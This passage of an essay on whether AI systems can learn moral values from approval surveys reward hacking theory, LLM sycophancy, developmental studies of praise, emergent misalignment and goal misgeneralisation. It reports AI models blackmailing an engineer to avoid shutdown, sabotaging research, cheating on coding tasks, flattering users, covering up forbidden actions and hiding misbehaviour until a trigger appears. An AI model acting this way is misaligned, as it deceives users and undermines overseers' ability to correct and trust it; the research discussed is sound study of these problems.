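Correcting the action values with the language model's scores reduced immorality by 39% and hardly slowed the agent down. With perfect moral information, correcting the action values left a tenth as much immorality as lowering the reward did. The games' points could outweigh a penalty of 0.5 on the reward, as in the litter game when the weight on civility was too small, but a penalty of 10 on the action value effectively banned the action.

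A ban suits agents that complete less than 4% of a game. The experts who finished the games had an immorality score of 14.12 per game, although their walkthroughs took few unnecessary immoral actions. An agent that got further would more often have to decide whether a wrong was justified, and the correction does not help with that decision. The language model's only input was the action, in the form "I take the lamp", so "I open the wallet" would get the same score whether the wallet robot was looking for an address or for cash. On a hard test of everyday moral judgement, the model was right only 63.4% of the time, which is poor by current standards.

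In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues built a larger successor, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. They again found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, which they reduced by using language models to steer agents away from harm. Better moral judgement can therefore improve this trade-off, but both benchmarks measure moral judgement against the annotators' labels.

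How well an approval model judges new acts depends on which acts it treats as alike. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) give the example of a robot scolded for stealing sweets. The robot should also become less willing to do other things that the person scolding it would consider harmful, without having to try each of them. Wynn and colleagues collected people's moral ratings of short descriptions of actions and used the ratings as rewards. In each of 1,000 rounds, an agent chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 50. Each agent had a fixed measure of how similar the actions were. The closer this measure was to people's own sense of similarity, the faster the agent learned and the fewer bad actions it took while learning. Two robots scolded for stealing sweets can therefore learn different lessons if one groups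 the act with other thefts and the other groups it with eating.

### What optimisation does to a proxy

The undertrained learner on the grid pursued predicted approval at the expense of what the caregiver wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this can happen. They call a proxy and a target *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

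J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_target(π) > J_target(π′)

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. An agent that switches from π to π′ does better by the proxy and worse by the target. The owners' thanks for returned wallets meet this definition if the target is honesty, because a thieving robot that paid compliments earned 0.755 and an honest one that paid none earned 0.70.

Leaving something out of the proxy is sometimes harmless. Suppose someone wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each room equally. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, any set of rooms that scores higher than another is at least as good for her. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though she would prefer to have those two cleaned.

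Such omissions are no longer safe when policies can choose at random. The main theorem shows that, on the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks them exactly as the target does or gives them all the same score.

An approval model has to learn how much better one act is than another, as well as which is better. Suppose that, for the wallet robot, keeping a wallet is worth 0, taking it to the police 0.5 and returning it to its owner 1, and that an approval model scores these acts 0, 0.6 and 1. The model ranks the acts correctly. A robot that returns 55% of wallets and keeps the rest averages 0.55 in both true value and approval score. If it starts taking every wallet to the police instead, its score rises to 0.6 but its true value falls to 0.5. The same thing can happen whenever the model's score for going to the police differs from 0.5, though if the score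 is too low, the switch that raises approval and lowers true value is away from the police. People's praise is a poor guide to how much better one act is than another.

Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum does not help, because the theorem applies to them too. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent is limited to any finite list of policies that behave differently, some safe proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target.

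They concede that their definition may be too strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if no training process would ever make the bad switch. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. This definition starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the target are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it does worse on the target than the reference policy. By this standard, the approval model in the example is not hackable, because its highest-scoring policy is to return every wallet.

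Whether optimisation does harm in practice therefore depends on how hard the agent pursues the proxy and on what it finds. Skalse and colleagues cite a study that trained agents on faulty rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed.

Selecting answers by approval can improve them while widening the gap between their approval scores and their merit. As a simple model, suppose an answer's approval score is its merit plus its charm, which vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will score about 3.55 on average. Selection has raised average merit from 0 to about 1.77, but it has raised charm by the same amount. Choosing directly by merit would have raised average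 merit to 2.5. If the most charming answers are also less honest, selecting from more answers may eventually reduce merit.

### Flattery in language models

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Users in trials before the release had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

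Models may learn to agree with people because people reward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly people reward it, using three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

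Agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each claim was valid. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap on Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment it was −2.3. So someone who is wrong about a moral question may get more approval for that view from one group of judges than from another. To find this, the researchers needed a standard of validity that did not come from the votes. They used the judgments of a model whose verdicts on flattery matched the majority view of three of the researchers in 92% of 299 test cases.

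Even a weak preference could have a large effect in training. Leaving out ties, a gap of 35.5% to 24.9% corresponds to a difference in approval score of Δ = ln(35.5/24.9) ≈ 0.355 in the standard kind of approval model. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best policy under that penalty changes the odds of an agreeable answer as follows:

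new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing increase about 35-fold. If the two answers were otherwise identical, a model that initially agreed half the time would end up agreeing 97% of the time.

Real training does not seem to work so simply. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured flattery after each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. One test checked whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, another whether it sided with the user's opinions, and a third how far it flattered people who asked for personal advice. Averaged over the three models, the flattery rates were:

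| Test | Before fine-tuning | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Shares the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the flattery was present before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when the developers of one model trained it on tasks with checkable answers, which involves no human approval.

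This evidence counts strongly against preference training as the sole cause of the flattery, but it doesn't rule out a role for human approval. The three models are small, and they learned from example answers, many of them written by larger models that had been through preference training. Some of the flattery may therefore have come indirectly from human approval. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred answers were more flattering on average than rejected ones in the data for all three models. For GPT-4o, users' ratings were a new and direct part of the reward.

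The problem remains when a model replaces human judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote marking instructions that emphasised values they thought likely to make an automated judge favour flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one whose instructions played down the same values. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models.

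Some researchers recommend collecting judgements from more representative groups and balancing the data, so that approval does not favour agreement when users need correction. Other researchers change how they describe the reward to the model. Both remedies must separate flattery from qualities people have good reason to want. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people rated conversations with chatbots, and their ratings consistently linked flattery with empathy.

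Users may also like flattery that makes them treat others worse. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They still rated its answers as better than those of a less flattering chatbot. If a developer used these ratings as a reward, the model would learn to withhold criticism from people who deserved it.

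## Whether the learner recognises the signal as a moral judgement

A high approval score does not show whether people liked an answer for its honesty or its charm. A learner that could tell when people were judging it morally might learn something different from the same score. Children can often tell when they are being judged morally, and psychologists have studied how much this matters by comparing different adult responses to the same good deed.

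### Praising the child or the act

In 1980 Joan Grusec and Erica Redler reported experiments in which children won prizes in a game and gave some of them to poor children. The experimenter told some of the children that giving was a nice and helpful thing to do. She told others that they were nice and helpful people, and she did not praise the rest. Both kinds of praise led children to donate more later. But when eight-year-olds could help in other ways, those she had called helpful people did more than those whose act she had praised. Five-year-olds and ten-year-olds did not show this difference.

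A designer would record both remarks as r = 1, so the wallet robot would learn the same thing from either. The eight-year-olds learned something more general from one remark than from the other, so they were responding to the wording as well as the approval.

Mills and Grusec (1989), in *Cognitive, Affective, and Behavioral Consequences of Praising Altruism*, found a similar result with eight- and nine-year-olds. Praise that credited a child's sharing to good character improved the children's later behaviour and how they saw themselves, while other praise did not. Grusec worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

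Praising character can also backfire. In 2020 Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues asked some four- and five-year-olds to "be helpers" and others "to help". The children then acted out scenes in which helping went wrong, such as spilling the milk they were pouring. The children asked to be helpers had a more negative attitude afterwards, and in a second experiment they helped less after running into difficulties. A child asked to be a helper may take spilling the milk as a sign that she isn't one, rather than as a mistake she can fix by trying again.

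Henderlong and Lepper (2002) reviewed the research in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* and concluded that praise can strengthen a child's intrinsic motivation, weaken it or leave it unchanged. They rejected the view that praise is simply verbal reinforcement. Praise works best when the child thinks it is sincere and when it credits something the child can control.

### Toys for helping

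If children responded only to the size of a reward, rewarding a good deed with a toy should never make them less helpful afterwards. Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested this in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, with children too young for much moral discussion. An adult at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and tried to reach it but couldn't. When a child handed it back, she gave some children a cube that worked a jingling toy, saying, "For this, you get a cube." She thanked others and told them that it was really nice. With the rest, she just took the object and went on with her work.

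After a child had helped five times, the adult stopped giving cubes or praise to anyone. The children now also had to leave a musical toy in order to help. Over nine further chances, they helped this often:

| Adult's earlier response | Later helping |
|---|---|
| Toy cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

The difference between praise and no response could easily be chance, but the toy group helped reliably less than either of the others.

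By contrast, the wallet robot's update formula predicts that a child who has received cubes will help at least as much after they stop as a child who never received any. Suppose helping is worth 0.6 to a child for its own sake and a cube adds 1. With α = 0.5, five rewarded acts raise the child's estimate from 0.6 to 1.57. When the cubes stop, the estimate falls back towards 0.6 but never goes below it. Warneken and Tomasello suggest instead that the reward turned helping into a means of getting something, so it no longer served a purpose when the cubes ran out.

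Disappointment could also explain the result. A child who expects a toy and gets nothing may feel cheated, in which case the cubes affected her mood more than her motive for helping. The praised children showed no clear drop in helping when the praise stopped, which is some evidence against this explanation, but children may mind losing a toy more than losing praise.

The experiment had only 12 children in each group and left out 18 others who clung to a parent or helped too rarely to finish the first part. Two children in the toy group stopped helping altogether. Without them, the group's average would have been about 64%, still well below the other groups' averages. Warneken and Tomasello also cite an earlier study by Richard Fabes and colleagues in which rewards reduced later helping among children aged six to twelve.

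Praise did no harm here, but it had no measurable benefit either, because these children already helped nearly every time. The result is therefore stronger evidence against giving material rewards for good behaviour than it is for praising it.

Pressure may have a similar effect to payment. Dewar (2020), in a survey of such research for parents, describes an experiment by Nadia Chernyak and Tamar Kushnir with 72 children aged three to five. Each child received a sticker and met a sad puppet. The experimenters told some children to give the puppet their sticker and let others choose. Those who had been free to choose shared more later. A record of actions would show the same gift whether the child had chosen to make it or had obeyed.

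### Explaining the harm

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman studied how parents respond when a child does something wrong. He distinguished *power assertion*, which covers force, threats and taking away privileges, from *induction*, in which a parent explains how the act affected someone else. Jane's parents used both after she kicked Jimmy. They took away her computer games and asked how she would feel in his place.

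In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared parents' discipline with several measures of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds' moral development, such as guilt after doing wrong. In middle-class families, children tended to score higher if their mothers explained harms and lower if their mothers relied on power. The pattern was much weaker in working-class families.

Hoffman later proposed that a mild show of authority makes the child stop and listen, and the explanation then directs her attention to the person she hurt. In his account, her sympathy turns into guilt because she caused the pain. Over time she remembers the rule but forgets who told her, so it comes to feel like her own. Too much force interferes with this, because a frightened child thinks about herself and the parent instead of the person she hurt.

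This would explain how other people's blame can become self-criticism, but the 1967 study cannot establish it, because parents may explain more to children who are already considerate and shout more at children who ignore explanations. Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow added in 1994 that discipline works only if the child both understands the parent's message and accepts it. For example, a child can understand that her mother thinks kicking is cruel but disagree with her.

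The parents in Hoffman's work and the experimenter in Grusec's added different things to a bare reward. The parents' "It hurt him" gives a reason that also applies to pinching and biting. The experimenter's "You are a helpful person" gives no reason to help anyone, but it gives the child an idea of what sort of person to be. Either addition could make a lesson more general, and researchers who train language models face the same two possibilities.

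### Moral rewards without moral words

A language model trained on a great deal of moral argument may not connect a particular reward with any of it. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, using rewards derived from moral theories. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

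One version of the model received a reward of −3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and 0 otherwise, to represent an ethics of duty. Another received the sum of both players' points, to represent utilitarianism, the theory that the best act is the one that produces the most total welfare. The prompt contained no moral words. Its labels for the two moves were "action1" and "action2", and its instruction was to get the highest possible score.

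Both versions learned what their rewards encouraged. The first almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators, and the second learned to cooperate with a partner that copied its last move. Some models that were at first rewarded only for their own points also played much less selfishly after switching to either moral reward.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The model trained on the norm kept to it in all of them. It usually defected after its partner defected, but hardly ever after its partner cooperated. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, including in a game where defecting would have increased the two players' combined welfare.

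The training game explains this failure. Cooperating gives a total of 6 points rather than 4 if the partner cooperates, and 4 rather than 2 if the partner defects. Because cooperating always gives 2 more points, a model that always cooperates earns the same reward as one that works out the totals each time, so the training did not favour the more complicated rule. Tennant and colleagues also suggest that the model may have been unable to take its partner's last move into account.

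The norm-trained model may have succeeded by following the numbers in the labels. Action3 replaced action1 and action4 replaced action2, so a model that had learned never to answer a lower-numbered move with a higher-numbered one could keep the norm in every game. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the models' behaviour changed, and the researchers concluded that a model could not reason about the labels in reverse. The trained models also tended to repeat their pattern of play when unrelated prompts offered the same two labels with no points at stake.

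*MoralReason* (2025) likewise objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the moral lesson had carried over. Its method trains the model's written reasoning as well as its choices. The effects of this training extended to new dilemmas for utilitarian and duty-based ethics, but not for virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Training on reasoning may therefore help. However, Tennant's two-billion-parameter model is very small by current standards, and a larger one might have learned more from numerical rewards alone.

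### The same act with a different request

A more direct test would keep the act the same and change only what it means. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by giving harmful advice or expressing hostility to humans. When the training requests gave the insecure code an innocent purpose, such as a lesson on computer security, the misbehaviour did not spread to unrelated conversations.

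These models learned by imitating examples, without praise or blame. Anthropic found a related effect with rewards in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less in other ways.

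So the wording changed what the models learned, even though the rewarded act was the same. This may be because a model treats each example as evidence about who wrote it. Suppose it starts by assuming that one programmer in a hundred is malicious, and that malicious programmers leave a security hole in 90% of their programs, while honest ones do so by accident in 2%. One insecure program raises the probability of malice from 1% to 31%, and a second raises it to 95%. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer will supply it, so the probability stays at 1%.

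Researchers at OpenAI found more direct evidence for this kind of explanation. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), they identified patterns of activity inside a model that corresponded to unpleasant characters, and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by changing the strength of these patterns.

Changing the wording may not remove the problem entirely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the broader misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. A model could then pass an ordinary test but misbehave when a real request happens to contain the trigger.

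### Teaching the reasons

If an innocent explanation can stop a model from generalising a bad lesson, a good explanation might help it generalise a moral one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Earlier versions of Claude had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers measured how often a model misbehaved in three types of dilemma, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

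They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation. This did surprisingly little. The researchers then produced new examples with instructions that told the AI to be honest or to respect rules and human decisions. They removed the instructions before training, but the answers still contained more discussion of why the AI should refuse. They also tried a different kind of lesson, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were as follows, with the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

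| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI refuses in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| AI refuses and discusses the ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test, and it did better on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training directly on refusals could improve the test results without improving behaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like those in the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone when tested, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

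The subject of the advice was not enough by itself to reduce misbehaviour much. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. They also tried using the approval model from Claude's ordinary training to select examples of refusals, but this worked worse than only checking that the AI had refused. Kutasov and colleagues think the approval model was a poor judge of such situations.

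The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations in which an AI set boundaries or stayed calm, and the stories did not target blackmail. In smaller models, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In the same month, Anthropic published another method, Model Spec Midtraining, which also teaches a model its principles before alignment training so that the training generalises better.

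### Where the lessons stop

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less successful early experiments, in which a model read documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs midway through training. Documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the model had read about good AIs or bad ones.

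The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results need not conflict. Kutasov and colleagues worked hard on the quality of their texts but do not know which features mattered. They also say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well as the ones they wrote. Their success is not enough to conclude that reading about good conduct generally makes a model behave well.

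Jack Lindsey is more pessimistic about Anthropic's own models in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

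Kutasov and colleagues expected their methods to do little against reward hacking in tasks that encouraged it, and wrote that Anthropic would also have to make its rewards consistent with the constitution. If a model reads that cheating is wrong but is then rewarded each time it cheats, it may well learn to cheat anyway. Lindsey's assessment is therefore compatible with their results, but it gives reason to doubt that explaining the reasons once will protect a model from everything it learns afterwards.

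### Grasping reasons or playing a character

Kutasov and colleagues think their best examples worked because they taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The comparison between 15% and 3% supports this, since the AI refused in both sets of examples and the sets differed mainly in their explanations. The advice also supports it, because the reasons against blackmail are the same whether the user or the AI is tempted. Hoffman would have expected a similar effect on a child who hears why kicking hurts.

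But text that gives good reasons also portrays someone who cares about them. A model could learn from it to continue in the voice of a conscientious person, which would improve its conduct in many situations at once. Telling an eight-year-old that she is a helpful person has a similar effect.

Several findings fit this second explanation better. Training on insecure code led the model both to write insecure code and to be hostile to humans, although the reasons for or against secure code don't support hostility. A character who secretly harms users might well have both traits. Stories about staying calm contain no argument against blackmail, but adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In one dilemma about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though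 the name doesn't affect the reasons against sabotage.

Models trained on the documents also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently describe Claude's values without fully adopting them.

The models' explanations of their choices are weaker evidence than they seem. Before the extra training, a model that chose blackmail might call it "an ethical gray area" and then put its assigned goal first. It could already identify the moral problem, so the training must have changed more than its ability to recognise one. After training on advice, a model rejected blackmail as manipulative and said that its goal did not justify every means. This is the right kind of reason, but a model imitating a principled character would write the same thing. Lindsey adds that recent models can do more of their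 reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a less reliable guide to why they act.

Neither explanation accounts for another experiment, in which Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises. The tools were useless for the tasks, and the users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the dilemmas. The descriptions added no moral argument and did not portray a better character. They probably made the exercises look more like the tests, where the model could use tools.

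To tell whether a model follows moral reasons or copies a nice character, researchers would need cases in which the act that looks decent is wrong. Blackmail is a poor test because both kinds of model will avoid it. The game in which cooperation lowers total welfare is a better test, and Tennant's utilitarian model failed it by cooperating. Another better test is a burglar's request for a wallet with someone else's keys in it. A robot that has only learned to sound honest might hand it over, while one that has learned why people should return wallets would refuse.

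The contrast is less sharp when the character is good. A wise and honest person would also notice the keys, so a model that portrayed her well enough would refuse for the same reasons she would. This leaves open whether the model's values would be about morality, but its behaviour would depend on how reliably it stayed in character. The results with changed names suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 did not do so reliably. A model that behaves well only under its own name could fail whenever a user asks it to play someone else.

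## What the learned values are about

A robot that stays in character as an honest person will reliably return lost wallets, but it may value honesty or only the appearance of honesty. Its training may contain nothing that separates the two.

### When every return has a witness

Suppose the robot returns 1,000 wallets in training, always in front of the owner, who praises it each time. Two standards predict this praise equally well. One is "returning a wallet is right", and the other is "being seen to return a wallet pays". Bayes' rule gives their relative odds after the training:

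P(right | data) / P(seen | data) = [P(right) / P(seen)] × [P(data | right) / P(data | seen)]

Both standards predict praise every time, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the robot's way of learning made "being seen" four times as likely as the other standard at the start, perhaps because it is simpler, it is still four times as likely after a million wallets.

A single return without a witness can provide more evidence. Suppose the robot pushes a wallet through the door of an empty house while a hidden camera films it, and the owner praises the robot a week later. If this praise has a probability of 0.9 under "right" and 0.1 under "seen", the odds of "right" to "seen" go from 1:4 to 9:4. This raises the probability of "right" from 20% to 69%, and a second such case raises it to 95%.

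People rarely supply these cases on their own, because they do not praise acts they do not know about. Spontaneous praise therefore covers the busy street thoroughly but hardly covers the empty one, where the two standards differ.

Developers of language models can have graders read a transcript of everything a model did, including what it did when no user was looking. This rules out the possibility that the model learned to behave well only when the user is watching. The model could still have learned to do what a grader will approve of after reading the transcript, rather than to do what is right. A grader cannot reward an act that leaves no trace in any record, so every rewarded example fits both explanations unless the grader makes a mistake.

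Systematic mistakes by graders favour the wrong standard, approval rather than rightness. Suppose graders misjudge two transcripts in a hundred, always because the model offered a confident excuse. A learner that detects this pattern can predict all hundred verdicts from what graders approve of. If it predicts them from what is right, allowing for 2% error, their probability is 0.98⁹⁸ × 0.02², or about 1 in 18,000, so the data favour approval by 18,000 to 1. Random mistakes would favour neither standard, because neither could predict them, and nor would perfect grading.

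### What moving the coin reveals

Researchers can find out which of two cues an agent has learned by separating the cues after training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

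In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike in reward hacking, the agent scores badly even on the reward it was trained on.

In this game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere.

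In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases that the researchers counted. Its training had rewarded both colour and shape, so the preference for colour came from the way the agent learned. A third agent earned points for opening chests with keys. When the researchers put it in a maze with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means, so people's own signals may lead agents to confuse the two.

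The CoinRun agent had two parts, a policy that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic is the closer match to the wallet robot's learned evaluation. Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images and found that it gave much higher values to the end of the level, while the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values to standing against the wall, but the policy moved the agent through it in all 114 trials. The agent's evaluations were therefore about the wall, while its policy was to move right, and neither was about the coin. A robot's ratings and its behaviour could also follow different features of a returned wallet.

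Later researchers have looked for ways to make an agent notice the ambiguity. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore levels with moved coins, without any reward, until it had formed two hypotheses about what its reward had been for. The agent then showed a person one picture for each hypothesis and asked which was right. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, it got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued both hypotheses without asking, 59.1% for an ordinary agent, and 55.5% for a program that only moved right.

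*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) replaces the goal of the best average score with that of the lowest worst-case *regret*, which is how far a policy's score in a given setting falls short of the best possible. Suppose the robot finds one wallet in 10,000 on an empty street, and it loses 1 point if it keeps that wallet instead of returning it. A robot that steals only there loses an average of 0.0001 points per wallet, which training on the average may never correct, but its regret on the empty street is 1 point. The paper proves that training that comes close to the lowest worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralisation, whereas training that comes close to the best average does not. Existing regret-based methods were more robust in simple grid worlds, although they did not always find a policy with such low worst-case regret.

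All these remedies require a way to score the deciding case. This is easy in CoinRun, because the program stores the coin's location. On the empty street, somebody has to judge what the robot ought to do, and a judge who cares only about appearances will not correct a robot that also cares only about appearances.

### Why a signal alone is not enough

These examples suggest a general argument:

1. A learner's values depend only on the signals it received in a finite number of cases.
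2. For any finite number of cases, some standard other than rightness predicts the same signals.
3. If two standards predict the same signals, the signals do not make the learner's values about one of them rather than the other.
4. Therefore signals alone cannot make a learner's values about what is right.

The second premise is hard to deny, because anyone can invent a standard such as "do what is right until next Tuesday, and then do whatever is profitable". Most of these standards are silly, but "do what graders approve of" is a serious alternative.

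The third premise is more open to dispute. It is stronger than the claim that an observer cannot tell which standard the robot has learned, because there might be a fact about this that nobody can determine from the training data. Some ethical naturalists think there is such a fact.

The first premise is false of every real learner. A robot starts out treating some rules as more likely than others, and a language model has read millions of pages before anyone praises it. If the premise were true, the same argument would show that children can't learn what "dog" means, because the finite number of cases in which a child hears the word also fit "dog, or fox after midnight". Children do learn it, so something besides the examples must contribute. The argument therefore establishes only that praise alone can't determine what the learned values are about. The dispute is about whether the missing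 part can come from the causes of praise, from the learner or from how the learner interprets praise.

### What regulates praise

The philosopher Richard Boyd offered a causal account of what moral words refer to. People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry, and the word referred to H₂O because H₂O was what they were responding to. Boyd thought that "good" similarly refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word. He suggested a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) applies the idea to praise and blame. If an act's tendency to make people happy regulates these practices, then "right" refers to that tendency, whether or not anyone realises it.

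On this account, the robot's values would be about honesty if honesty controls the owners' praise. This rules out the silly standards, since next Tuesday has never affected whether anyone praises a robot. It is less effective at ruling out serious competitors. In the earlier example, a compliment raised the robot's reward more than honesty did, so its values would be partly about charm.

Boyd could answer this because he also required that what people say with a word tend to become more accurate over time. Owners who thank a charming thief can change their minds when they later discover the theft, but a robot that has stopped learning cannot revise its values when they do. Continued correction would then help determine what the robot's values are about, as well as how accurate they are.

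Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked Boyd's causal account with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours where a different property regulates the use of "right". Our use might follow the consequences of acts, for example, while theirs follows certain duties. Suppose an Earthling says that it is right to break a promise to save several people some trouble, and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't. On Boyd's account they are talking about different properties, so both can be correct. But most people feel that the two disagree. By contrast, if the liquid that Twin Earthlings call "water" is not H₂O, a visitor who calls it something else isn't disagreeing with them.

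The robot taught by pickpockets is a small version of the same case. It values keeping wallets highly, while a robot from an honest town gives this a low value. If each value is about whatever regulated the praise in that robot's town, the two robots do not disagree about theft.

Philosophers still argue about the objection. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that it doesn't apply to Boyd's theory, which places an epistemic condition on what a word refers to as well as a causal one. Jorn Sonderholm argues that the intuitions behind the thought experiment are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend them against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Whoever is right about human words, the case for a shared subject is weaker for the robots than for the two planets. Twin Earthlings give reasons, criticise one another and use "right" to settle what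 to do together, while the wallet robot only has a number that makes it more likely to return a wallet.

### Starting odds and varied judges

The missing part may instead come from the learner. A million witnessed returns would leave starting odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "right" unchanged, just as they do odds of 1 to 4. Humans may begin with an advantage of this kind. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which we have received rewards, so that we come to value those situations for their own sake. Emotions help with the grouping. Losing a first love and losing a treasured possession have nothing physical in common, but both make people sad because both are losses. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that an agent's values lie partly in how it divides up possibilities,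 not only in the numbers it assigns to them. If the robot's categories are "wallet in hand" and "wallet delivered", it won't value honesty, whatever numbers it assigns to them.

But a learner's tendencies may favour the wrong standard, as the preference for colour over shape suggests. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring reward more often. A language model has read a great deal about both honesty and how to impress an examiner, so its tendencies may not favour honesty.

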